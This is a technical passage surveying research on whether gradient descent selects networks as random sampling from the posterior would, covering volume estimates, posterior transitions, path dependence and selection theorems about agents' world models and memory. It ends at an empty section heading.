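The learning coefficient gives the rate at which volume shrinks but not the volume itself, which also depends on the constant term in the free energy. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume directly, as the probability that a random draw from the initial distribution lands in a neighborhood of the trained network. They usually define the neighborhood by behavior, extending it along each straight line from the trained parameters until the outputs differ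 from the original ones by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats.

The basic method for estimating volume picks random directions, finds the distance r to the edge in each, and averages r^N, where N is the number of parameters. This is an easy way to measure a shape in low dimensions. But with 31 million parameters, a direction in which r is larger by one part in a million contributes about 3 × 10¹³ times as much to the average. Nearly all the volume lies in rare long directions that a random sample misses, so the estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

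To correct for this, Scherlis and Belrose sample flat directions more often and divide each result by a factor that offsets the extra sampling. They find the flat directions with little extra computation by using statistics that Adam, a common optimizer, already keeps during training. The estimate is right on average and never negative, so the chance that it exceeds ten times the true volume is at most 10%. If two versions of the method give different volumes, the larger is therefore almost always more accurate.

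For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000, or about 12 zeros per parameter. The volume shrank steadily during training, as expected if the network needed increasingly precise parameters. Scherlis and Belrose also trained image networks with an extra loss term that rewarded errors on a separate set of images. These "poisoned" networks still had a low training loss, but they generalized worse and ended up with a smaller volume than normal networks. The difference appeared even when they measured behavior only on ordinary training images, where the two kinds of network behaved alike. Early in training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume because the extra term slowed its learning, so comparing volumes is informative only between networks that fit the training data equally well.

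Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true values. When they varied the cutoff on Pythia, the volume changed at the rate for an ordinary bowl, which corresponds to λ = N/2, whereas studies of the local learning coefficient find much lower values. They suspect that their measure of behavior or the shape of the initial distribution explains the difference. The estimate also covers only one neighborhood. Other parts of parameter space, including copies of the network with its units reordered, compute the same function, so the function's prior probability is higher than the estimate for that neighborhood.

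### The data needed to reach an improbable target

A network with a probability of one in 10^360,000,000 can still be learnable, even though guess-and-check can't find it. For pass-or-fail tasks, Buzaglo and colleagues give a bound on the data needed that grows only with −log p̃, where p̃ is the prior probability of the true rule. The bound follows from two simple estimates.

A model equivalent to the true rule always passes, so guess-and-check stops no later than the first time it draws one. The chance that the first k draws contain no such model is (1 − p̃)^k, which is less than e^(−p̃k). Taking k = log(2/δ)/p̃ makes this at most δ/2. So with probability at least 1 − δ/2, guess-and-check returns one of the first k models, and it could have drawn all k before seeing any data.

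A model that errs on at least a fraction ε of inputs passes N independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). The chance that any of k such models passes is at most ke^(−εN). This is also at most δ/2 if

$$N \ge \frac{\log k + \log(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon} = \frac{-\log\tilde p + \log(2/\delta) + \log\log(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The two chances of failure add up to at most δ. Replacing the last two terms in the numerator with 3 log(2/δ) covers rounding and gives the published bound.

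The bound is useful only if we can estimate how small p̃ is. Buzaglo and colleagues estimate it for networks whose weights take a limited number of values, including zero, with every value equally likely. They suppose that a narrow "teacher" network produces the labels, and ask how often a wide "student" network computes the same function by chance. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, this happens if a few of the student's hidden units match the teacher's and the others have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can be anything.

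Suppose the student has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 16 possible values for each weight, and the teacher has three hidden units. The student has 101,000 weights, but only 1,300 of them have to take particular values: 300 incoming weights and all 1,000 outgoing ones. Therefore p̃ is at least 16^(−1300), and −log p̃ is at most 3,604. Getting the error rate below 10% with 99% confidence takes at most 36,200 examples, whereas the standard bound that counts all the student's weights would require 2.8 million. Guess-and-check could need 10¹⁵⁶⁵ draws to find the answer, so the bound describes what the posterior contains without showing how to reach it.

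Buzaglo and colleagues also bound the share of passing networks that are bad. With 40,000 examples in this case, almost certainly fewer than one in 10²⁸ passing networks has an error rate of 10% or more. An optimizer could still steer toward one of these exceptions, as training on a poisoned loss does. If no narrow teacher fits the labels, the bound may require more data than anyone has.

### Transitions in the posterior and in training

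The free energy formula predicts that the posterior will jump from one region to another as data accumulate. Chen and colleagues tested this on a network small enough that they could calculate the losses and some of the learning coefficients exactly. The network compresses six numbers into two, then outputs an estimate of the original six. In each example, only one of the six numbers is nonzero. The weights assign each number an arrow in the plane, and in the solutions they studied, the arrows form regular polygons. The network represents five of the numbers when the polygon is a pentagon and all six when it is a hexagon.

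The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a λ of 8.5. The hexagon's λ is higher by 3/2 because it fixes three more parameters, namely the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and a bias. The hexagon also has larger weights, which a normal prior makes less probable, and this adds 2.75 to its free energy. Setting the two free energies equal gives

$$-0.02055\,n + 1.5\log n + 2.75 = 0$$

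which puts the switch at 601 examples. Without the constant, the answer would be about 445. Chen and colleagues then sampled the posterior directly, using ten datasets of each size, and saw the change from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples. The agreement is good evidence that an asymptotic formula can work at modest n, at least where someone can calculate every quantity in it. Below about 400 examples their classification of the samples became unreliable.

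Training by SGD visited the same kinds of solution. The loss stayed level near one polygon and then dropped as the network moved to another, and the estimated λ rose with each drop. But Chen and colleagues never observed SGD moving from the pentagon to the hexagon, which is the clearest transition in the posterior. In one set of runs, the networks started near a four-sided arrangement and trained on 1,000 examples. With that much data, the formula favors the hexagon over the pentagon by about 1,700 to 1, so a confident prediction of the hexagon from the posterior alone would have been wrong. The two regions may be too far apart, or separated by a barrier of high loss that SGD rarely crosses.

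Chen and colleagues therefore propose only the converse, that whenever training moves between two solutions, the posterior makes the same move at some dataset size n. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Most of the transitions they observed fit it. The analysis was inconclusive for two transitions, because the predicted switch occurs at such small n that the result depends on uncertain constants.

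*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs of inputs and outputs, related by a hidden rule plus noise, and the network had to predict each output from the earlier pairs. The rules came from a fixed list of M. A network can memorize the list and work out which rule applies, or it can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works for rules that aren't on the list. Memorizing gives a lower loss for any finite M, but the advantage shrinks as the list grows, and storing a longer list takes more precise parameters.

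The free energy formula suggests three outcomes. For a short list, memorizing has both the lower loss and the lower λ, so training should go straight to it. For a list of medium length, regression has the lower λ and should come first, with memorization replacing it later. For a long list, training should end before that switch happens. The 2.65-million-parameter networks roughly followed this pattern. With lists of 16 to 128 rules, they approached regression and then switched to memorization, and with 362 or more they ended at regression. The estimated λ of the memorizing networks rose with M and passed that of regression at about the list length where networks began to approach regression before memorizing, although it unexpectedly stopped rising above M = 32.

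However, the posterior should always shift from regression to memorization eventually, because memorization has a lower loss, while the trained networks above the threshold showed no sign of shifting. Carroll and colleagues list insufficient capacity, too little training, lost ability to learn, and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning as possible reasons, but their analysis did not settle which is right. The comparison also substitutes training steps for n, which no theorem justifies.

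Grokking shows why the substitution is risky. A network that groks first memorizes its training set and only much later, often suddenly, begins to generalize. The number of examples stays the same, and the network usually moves toward a simpler solution, the opposite direction from the polygons and the memorized lists. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ only to rank solutions that fit about equally well, and treat the timing as a separate question about the optimizer. On their account, the posterior for the fixed dataset can favor the generalizing solution from the start, while SGD stays at the memorizing one for thousands of steps.

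## Checking whether gradient descent selects as random sampling would

SGD can stay at a memorizing solution for thousands of steps while the posterior favors a generalizing one, so predicting the result of training from the posterior requires some evidence that the optimizer selects solutions as the posterior does. One modified form of gradient descent provably does this. For ordinary training, the evidence comes from experiments on models small enough to compare trained networks with randomly sampled ones.

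### Gradient steps with added noise

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with a random push at every step. With φ for the prior density and L_n for the average loss on n examples, as before, let U(θ) = nL_n(θ) − log φ(θ). Each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla U(\theta_t) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi_t$$

where η is the step size and ξ_t is a fresh set of independent standard normal numbers. If the steps are small and the process runs long enough, the share of time it spends in any region equals the region's posterior probability.

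A single parameter is enough to show why. Imagine a vast number of copies of the process, with density p(θ). The gradient carries copies downhill, which produces a flow of −p(θ)U′(θ). The noise pushes copies in both directions equally, so more of them leave a crowded place than enter it, and this produces a flow of −p′(θ). The density stops changing when the two flows cancel:

$$p'(\theta) = -p(\theta)\,U'(\theta) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(\theta) \propto e^{-U(\theta)} = e^{-nL_n(\theta)}\,\varphi(\theta)$$

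The right-hand side is the posterior with the exponential weight from before, at β = 1.

The prior affects every step. If it is a normal distribution, its gradient pulls each weight toward zero in proportion to the weight's size, which engineers call weight decay. The effect of the starting point eventually fades. In ordinary training without weight decay, the initial distribution affects the result only through the starting point.

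Ordinary SGD also has the wrong noise for sampling from the posterior, because its noise comes from the choice of batch and is stronger in some directions than in others. Suppose the loss forms a valley that curves 100 times as sharply across as along. Langevin noise spreads the parameters ten times as far along the valley as across it, which matches the posterior. If the variance of the noise is instead 100 times as large across the valley as along it, the parameters spread equally far in both directions. Mingard and colleagues note that SGD, with its uneven noise, doesn't converge exactly to the posterior. Batch noise also vanishes wherever the gradient is zero on every example, so it can't move the network away from such a point.

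The process also needs enough time to cross repeatedly between two valleys if it is to visit them in the right proportions. The wait for a crossing grows roughly exponentially with the height of the ridge between them. A ridge 30 nats high in U multiplies the wait by about e³⁰, or ten trillion. Mingard and colleagues warn that analogies with this kind of equilibrium may hold only on prohibitively long timescales. They stopped most of their runs after the first pass through the data that ended with no training errors.

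The theory also holds only for small steps. In a valley with curvature a, a learning rate of η makes the variance of the parameters 1/(1 − ηa/2) times what it would be in the limit of small steps. The variance is doubled at ηa = 1, and above ηa = 2 each step overshoots by more than the last until the parameters leave the valley. A large learning rate therefore excludes narrow valleys, even those with high posterior probability.

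### Why the frequencies might agree anyway

Mingard and colleagues give a heuristic argument that doesn't require SGD to reach equilibrium. The posterior probability of a function depends on the volume of the parameter settings that compute it, while its frequency under SGD depends on the size of its basin of attraction. If volumes vary over many orders of magnitude, basin sizes probably vary with them. An optimizer bias that favors some functions by a factor of a thousand would then rarely change which functions dominate.

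They find a closer analogy in evolution, where a search that stops early tends to find whatever is common. For example, random changes to RNA sequences reach a folded structure with a probability roughly proportional to the share of random sequences that fold into it. Biologists call this the arrival of the frequent. The analogy suits training that stops at the first success, but it is only an analogy. It also implies that gradient descent and random sampling should agree less when the prior is less biased.

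### A million training runs

For their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. They trained it a million times with SGD on the same 10,000 images and recorded the labels each trained network gave to 100 test images. They also drew a million samples from the posterior of the corresponding Gaussian process, which is the network's infinite-width limit.

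The two procedures had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both cases. A function's frequencies under the two procedures typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

That agreement is remarkable, given that about 10³⁰ labelings of the test images were possible, but it rests on less information than this number suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so multiplying the error rates of single images gives a good estimate of how often a whole labeling occurs. Comparing the labelings is therefore close to comparing two lists of 100 error rates, and the agreement mostly means that both procedures tend to misclassify the same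 images. Such a comparison could miss a difference like the one between signatures and stamps, which affects many unusual inputs at once and no ordinary ones.

The frequencies also correlated for convolutional networks that classified pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), for a text network that classified film reviews, and for a small set of ionosphere measurements. Some matches were less close, perhaps because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, requires a further approximation to the posterior. On MNIST, the match became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

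Mingard and colleagues chose wide layers to stay near the infinite-width limit. The criteria in their main comparison differ slightly, because the Gaussian process has to produce outputs near +1 or −1 on the training images, while SGD stops once every output has the right sign. Peleg and Hein object that the Gaussian process approximation requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. An error in the approximation would more likely have reduced the agreement with SGD than created it, so the objection matters most for networks that depend heavily on feature learning, which the Gaussian process leaves out.

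Mingard and colleagues also tried to predict SGD's results with the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Although the kernel models gradient descent, it predicted SGD no better than random sampling did, and it missed functions that accounted for about a third of the SGD runs. They suspect the tiny steps are responsible.

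The agreement broke down when they randomized 20% of the training labels. The average test error was 5.8% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for the trained networks. Functions that both procedures found accounted for 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the training runs, so about three in four runs ended at a function absent from the posterior samples. This fits the heuristic argument, because wrong labels rule out the simplest functions and leave a huge number of mediocre ones whose volumes differ less.

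Optimizer settings affected generalization even on clean data. With cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimizer, the average error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 images to 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at the larger batch size lowered the error to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches improved generalization instead. Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects, and separate the question of why large networks generalize at all from how tuning improves them. A typical labeling of the test images gets about half of them wrong, so the prior accounts for most of the drop from 50% to 2%. But a factor of two in the error rate is still large for someone comparing two candidate rules.

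### The volume hypothesis

Chiang's group avoided the Gaussian-process approximation by training actual networks with several gradient-free methods, including guess-and-check and pattern search. With few training examples, these methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Networks that fit the training data can still generalize poorly. In a toy example, the group deliberately trained networks to fit 11 training examples but fail on five test examples.

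Their explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that among parameters that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up most of the volume. If so, almost any method that fits the data would find a network that generalizes well, and the implicit bias of SGD (its tendency to favor some networks that fit the data over others) would matter less. Scherlis and Belrose point out that the supporting tests used very simple tasks.

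"Volume" here means the total over all good solutions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that individual minima don't need to be large if there are many of them, and that flatter minima may exist that gradient descent never finds. Suppose one flat basin has a volume of 1,000 and a million narrow ones each have a volume of 1. A point drawn at random from their combined volume lands in a narrow basin 99.9% of the time. Measuring the flatness around one trained network therefore can't determine whether the hypothesis is true.

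Pakman and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Whether a model generalizes well depends on the inputs it will receive and the correct answers to them, and the training set alone doesn't determine either. In the scanned-page example, both the signature rule and the stamp rule generalize to pages from the original source, so good models fill nearly all the volume. On signed pages without stamps, bad models fill four times as much volume as good ones, although the networks and their volumes are the same. Pakman and colleagues therefore treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias and not as an independent explanation.

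### The scale of the initial weights

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein found that a poor choice of initial weights accounted for part of the agreement Chiang's group had reported. Chiang's group drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 small image networks per method, all correctly labeling the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initialization, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check 82.8%. With Kaiming initialization, a standard method that sets the size of the weights based on the number of inputs, SGD rose to 96.3%, but guess-and-check showed no similar improvement.

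The reason is that multiplying all the weights in a layer of their ReLU networks by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which output is larger, so the scale of the weights doesn't affect the prior over classifications or guess-and-check. It does affect SGD. With two classes, the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct output minus the wrong one. As m increases, the loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.475 at m = 0.1 and about 0.00005 at m = 10. Large initial weights make m large as soon as the labels are right, so training nearly stops there. With smaller weights, SGD keeps changing the weights and increases the training images' margins, which are their distances from the boundary between the classes.

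This suggests that guess-and-check and SGD met different criteria. Guess-and-check stopped at zero training error, while well-initialized SGD went on to produce wide margins, so a fair prediction should also condition on wide margins. But this is at most part of the explanation. After a single pass through the data, SGD's networks had margins comparable to those from guess-and-check, and among networks in the same margin range, SGD's still had better test accuracy.

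Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. Test accuracy rose in almost every case, to about the level that SGD reached from newly initialized weights. So networks that generalize this well exist, but they occupy only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the training data.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks, using up to 32 MNIST images or 24 CIFAR-10 images. Making the networks wider improved SGD but left guess-and-check about the same, and the chance that a random network fit the data didn't change either. Making them deeper hurt guess-and-check, while SGD got worse or stayed the same. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the harm from depth comes from the architecture.

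Chiang's group reported that guess-and-check improves with width. They compared networks of different widths at equal loss, computed after dividing the outputs by a measure of the total size of the weights. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how fast the output can change with the input, the trend reversed. Peleg and Hein rely mainly on average test accuracy, which is the same whichever divisor is used.

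### Larger training sets

Guess-and-check can't go much beyond 32 examples. A model guessing at random among ten classes would label all 600 images in a training set correctly with probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. To study larger training sets, researchers estimate volumes of parameter space with methods from statistical physics, where entropy means the logarithm of a volume. Zhang (2022) did this in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* for a small network that had to separate points arranged in spirals. Among parameter settings with zero training error, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, and more so in deeper networks.

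Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended the approach to other tasks, with larger training sets than Peleg and Hein's. Among networks with low training loss, the most common test performance was often at least as good as SGD's. This is stronger support than the volume hypothesis needs, since it doesn't require random networks to do better than trained ones. But according to the published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), the advantage is greater in narrower networks. Pakman and colleagues add that in one of the examples it disappears once the network is wide enough.

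Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict with Peleg and Hein, so they varied it directly. Each weight in their networks could only be +1 or −1. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that label A training images correctly and have a test accuracy of Q. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, wanders through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and accepts a move with probability

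$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{g(\text{current }A, Q)}{g(\text{proposed }A, Q)}\right)$$

With the correct g, the walk would visit every combination of A and Q equally often, even the rare ones. The algorithm starts with equal estimates of g for all combinations. Each time the walk visits a combination, the algorithm raises the estimate for it, in smaller and smaller increments, until the visits even out. The accuracy to expect from guess-and-check is then the most common value of Q among settings that fit every training image. The longest of these calculations took 645 hours.

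The table gives test accuracy on MNIST, with all ten digits, for their base network of about 76,000 weights. Gradient descent uses the whole training set at each step.

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Gradient descent's lead shrank from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues found a smaller lead at 600 images than at 30 for all three architectures, on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, although the decline wasn't always steady. With a deeper network on MNIST, the lead fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. They conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

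However, these results don't show that the gap between random sampling and gradient descent eventually closes. With 600 images, random sampling was still 5 to 14 points behind in every comparison, and whether it is catching up depends on the measure. In the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, that ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

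It's also unclear how far these results carry over to ordinary networks. A weight that can only be +1 or −1 can't change gradually, so Pakman and colleagues used a special training method for binary weights. They present the study as a way to isolate geometric effects, not as a model of large-scale training. In five of their six comparisons, random sampling did better with a wider network, whereas Peleg and Hein found no general benefit from width. Pakman and colleagues attribute the difference to the particular networks and datasets.

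### Width and depth in matrix factorization

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies width and depth in a model simple enough for proofs. The task is to reconstruct an unknown table of numbers from measurements that don't cover all of it. This is possible if the table has low rank. In a table of rank one, for example, every row is a multiple of a single row. If the first row is 1, 2 and the second starts with 3, its missing entry must be 6.

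The model represents the table as a product of d matrices,

$$W = W_d\,\sigma(W_{d-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1)\cdots)$$

where d is the depth, the size of the inner matrices is the width k, and σ is an activation function applied to every entry. Guess-and-check draws all the matrices at random until the training loss is below a fixed threshold.

Alexander and colleagues proved that guess-and-check gets worse as the width grows. Under the prior, the entries of a very wide product behave like independent normal variables. Knowing three entries of the small table then doesn't help predict the fourth, which is as likely to be near −6 as near 6. In general, as the width grows, the posterior probability of a good reconstruction approaches the prior probability, so guess-and-check becomes no better than a random draw that ignores the data. With normally distributed weights, the difference between the two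 probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small random weights succeeds at depth two with σ(x) = x and suitable measurements. Together, the two results prove that gradient descent can do better than random sampling.

Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random square matrices stretches one direction far more than any other, so the product is usually close to rank one. A deep prior therefore makes 6 the likely value of the missing entry. For a true table of rank one, again with σ(x) = x and suitable measurements, the probability that guess-and-check fails to generalize is at most on the order of 1/d.

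In experiments with 5 × 5 tables and 15 measurements, the accuracy of guess-and-check fell with width and rose with depth, as the theorems predict. The theorems use different priors, though, because only the depth theorem rescales the matrices to give their product a fixed size. The depth theorem also assumes the kind of target that the deep prior favors, so it doesn't conflict with Peleg and Hein's finding that depth hurts on small image tasks. The width theorem keeps the threshold fixed, so guess-and-check might still generalize at any given width if the threshold were low enough. It also requires an activation function with σ(−x) = −σ(x), which rules out ReLU.

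The width result is consistent with the close match that Mingard and colleagues found in wide networks. In the infinite-width limit, similar images still have correlated outputs, so a label for one helps predict the other. In the wide factorization, the outputs for separate measurements become uncorrelated, and learning about the unmeasured part requires feature learning, which the limit removes.

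### Path dependence

The result of conditioning does not depend on the order of the training data, because a model's weight is a product with one factor for each example. A training process has low path dependence if the frequencies of its results depend almost entirely on the prior and the criterion. It has high path dependence if they also depend heavily on the course of training, such as which examples came first or how large the steps were.

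How much runs differ isn't evidence of how path-dependent training is. Guess-and-check has no path dependence, yet in the scanned-page example it returns the signature rule in one run out of five and the stamp rule in the other four. Path-dependent training might return the stamp rule in every run, even though the posterior gives the signature rule 20%, if stamps are easy to learn early and nothing later in training displaces the stamp rule.

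Measuring path dependence requires holding the prior and the criterion fixed while varying the route training takes, whereas the test for a common prior varies the dataset. Suppose the developers train 200 networks with the most clearly stamped pages first and 200 with those pages last, using the same pages and reaching the same final loss. If 40 networks in the first group and 90 in the second follow the signature rule, the difference is more than five standard errors, and no single posterior can account for both frequencies. Developers could run the same comparison with different batch sizes, learning rates or optimizers.

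Some of the earlier results are tests of this kind. When Peleg and Hein changed the scale of the initial weights, they left the prior over classifications and the requirement of zero training error unchanged, but the average accuracy of SGD rose from 83.6% to 96.3%. Part of this difference may come from the wider margins, which amount to a stricter criterion. Their restarts show less path dependence, because SGD reached about the same accuracy from a network that already fit the data as from fresh weights. Calling a process path-dependent therefore makes little sense without saying which changes in the route affect it.

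When path dependence is high, predicting the final model requires working out which models training can reach at each stage. For example, SGD never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the hexagon had a much higher posterior probability.

### When to use the posterior as a first approximation

No one has compared a large language model with random draws that fit its training data, so for such systems the case for using the posterior is indirect. The approximation is most reasonable under these conditions:

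1. The posterior odds are extreme. In Mingard and colleagues' main comparison, the frequency of a single function was typically off by less than a factor of ten. If two such errors go in opposite directions, they can change the odds between two functions by a factor of nearly 100, so a predicted preference of 4:1 means little.
2. The criterion includes whatever the optimizer keeps improving after the last training error disappears, such as the margin.
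3. The training set is large for the task, and nearly all its labels are correct. The gap was widest with 30 examples, and the match with the Gaussian process failed when a fifth of the labels were random.
4. The prior comes from networks of realistic width. If the task depends on feature learning, a Gaussian process is a poor substitute.
5. Reasonable changes to the order of the data, the batch size, the learning rate and the initial weights have little effect on how often each result occurs, at the same final loss.
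6. A smaller version of the system matches random sampling on the inputs where the candidate models disagree. For the scanned pages, that means signed pages without stamps.
7. Training can actually reach the favored models. Reinforcement learning, for example, can't directly reward a behavior that the model never tries, even if a random draw from the prior would sometimes produce it.

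## Inferring internal structure from success

Two models can give the same answers in different ways, so the posterior over functions doesn't determine how a trained model works inside. We can still infer that it has a property if the property is necessary, meaning that every model that meets the success criterion has it. The inference is weaker if the property is typical, meaning that models with it hold most of the posterior probability. In the scanned-page example, every model that passes must react differently to the signed and unsigned training pages, so that property is necessary. Detecting stamps is only typical, since the stamp shortcut has 80% of the posterior.

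A necessary property is much safer to predict. It follows from the criterion alone, so it holds under any prior, and for gradient descent as well as guess-and-check, provided that the final model meets the criterion. But it tends to be a weak property, because even the strangest successful model must have it.

### Selection theorems

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, calls a result a "selection theorem" if it describes which kinds of agent a selection process, such as evolution or training, will favor across a broad class of environments. Many older results of this kind concern only behavior. Coherence theorems, for example, show that an agent whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. But in *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues note that it may be possible to assign beliefs and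 a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random. They also criticize the good regulator theorem of 1970, according to which anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. They object that a policy that always takes the same action can count as a model under that theorem.

Their own theorem concerns what a successful agent must have learned about its real environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the scanner and then pressing its button, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best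 possible probability. Then its choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof shows how to infer a probability from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing the scanner's button feeds a page with probability 0.3. The agent must press it 100 times. It succeeds if it first turns left and then feeds at most r pages, or first turns right and then feeds more than r. It can't influence the scanner, so it should choose the likelier option. With r = 29, the chance of feeding more than 29 pages is 54%, so an optimal agent turns right. With r = 30, the chance of feeding at most 30 is 55%, so it turns left. An observer who gives the agent this goal for every r from 0 to 100 can see where it switches and infer that the probability is about 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.2 can make the wrong choice only at r =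 29 and r = 30, where the options are nearly even. Each press adds two subgoals, so the goal has a depth of 201, and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.051.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the scanner jams with probability 0.001, the bound on the error is 0.0035, so it may be impossible to tell from the agent's choices that the scanner ever jams. There is no guarantee for agents that pursue only goals about the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even the optimal policy for such goals puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

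The claim that agents "contain" world models means only that an outsider can recover the transition probabilities from the policy, not that the agent uses them to plan. A giant table listing the right action for every goal and every history would also contain a world model in this sense, because the proof uses only the agent's choices.

The recovered model can also lack causal information. An agent could handle every goal in the office without knowing whether a signature leads clerks to add a stamp or a stamp leads them to add a signature. It would need to know this only if it had to handle a change in either practice.

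The premise is demanding because it covers every goal up to the given depth, although the proof uses only a small set of them. Richens and colleagues tested agents that don't meet it, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell at about the rate in the theorem as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

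The theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption for δ below 1/2. The limit makes sense because an agent that chooses left or right by coin toss succeeds half the time whatever the scanner does, so it never falls below half the best possible rate even though its choices reveal nothing about the scanner. Without the assumption, the error bound in the scanner example with δ = 0.2 rises from 0.051 to 0.081. The paper also covers agents that see only part of their environment.

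### What an agent's memory must distinguish

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement on every goal with one on average performance and derives conclusions about the agent's memory. The method turns predictions into bets. Suppose the better side of a bet wins with probability 1/2 + m, and the agent bets on the worse side with probability w. Its regret is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible:

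$$1 - \frac{(1-w)\left(\tfrac12+m\right) + w\left(\tfrac12-m\right)}{\tfrac12+m} = \frac{4mw}{1+2m}$$

If the better side of a bet wins 90% of the time, an agent with 5% regret chooses the worse side less than 6% of the time. If the better side wins only 55% of the time, an agent with the same regret can choose the worse side 27.5% of the time. Low regret therefore constrains an agent's choices tightly only on bets with a clear favorite.

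Now suppose a page lies face down and the agent has to bet on whether it has a signature. Given what the agent saw earlier, the probability of a signature is 90% in the first case and 10% in the second, but its current view is the same in both. If its memory is also in the same state, it bets on "signed" with the same probability q in both cases. It chooses the worse side with probability 1 − q in the first case and q in the second. These add up to 1, so the average regret over the two cases is 44% whatever q is. An agent with lower average regret must have a memory that differs between the two cases.

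Unlike the theorem about world models, this is a claim about the agent's internal state. The memory only has to distinguish two histories, so a complete recording of everything the agent has seen would suffice. Nayebi also proves that simple bets are not in general enough to recover probabilities, since an optimal agent makes the same bet on a signature whether its chance is 60% or 90%. Recovering the probabilities requires bets against lotteries with known chances of winning. With ten such lotteries for each prediction and an average regret of 1%, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

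These conclusions depend on the tasks in the test. An agent that has only ever bet on pages with both marks or neither doesn't need to distinguish signatures from stamps. Nayebi also argues that capable agents will develop modules for different kinds of task and persistent variables that resemble functional parts of emotion, but the theorems support a weaker claim. When tasks fall into separate blocks, the memory must keep the distinctions each block requires, though a memory without separate modules could do that. If two situations call for opposite confident bets, the memory must differ between them. The comparison with emotion is an interpretation of that requirement. Another result, that two successful agents must have equivalent memories, assumes that neither memory makes distinctions the tasks don't require.

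### Loops in finite policies

Ruling out lookup tables requires an assumption about policies' internal structure. Suppose every policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads the goal and the history so far one symbol at a time, changes state after each symbol, and takes the action assigned to its final state. A lookup policy is then a finite table plus a default action for every case outside it.

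Suppose the environment gains states and goals without limit, and we count a policy's expected successes over all combinations of starting state and goal. If a lookup policy's table lists 1,000 combinations, the policy takes its default action on all the others, so it can gain at most 1,000 successes over one that always takes that action. This gain becomes negligible as the environment grows. A policy whose successes grow faster than those of every one-action policy can't be a lookup policy, so it must take at least two different actions on infinitely many inputs each.

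A finite machine can do this only with loops. Infinitely many inputs must include some with more symbols than the machine has states, and reading one of those returns the machine to a state it has already visited. So a policy this robust must contain loops that lead to at least two different actions, whereas in a lookup policy every loop leads to the default action. This establishes only a little about the policy's internal structure, because a machine that turned left on inputs of even length and right on inputs of odd length would also have such loops, and it would be nothing like an agent.

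### The agent structure problem

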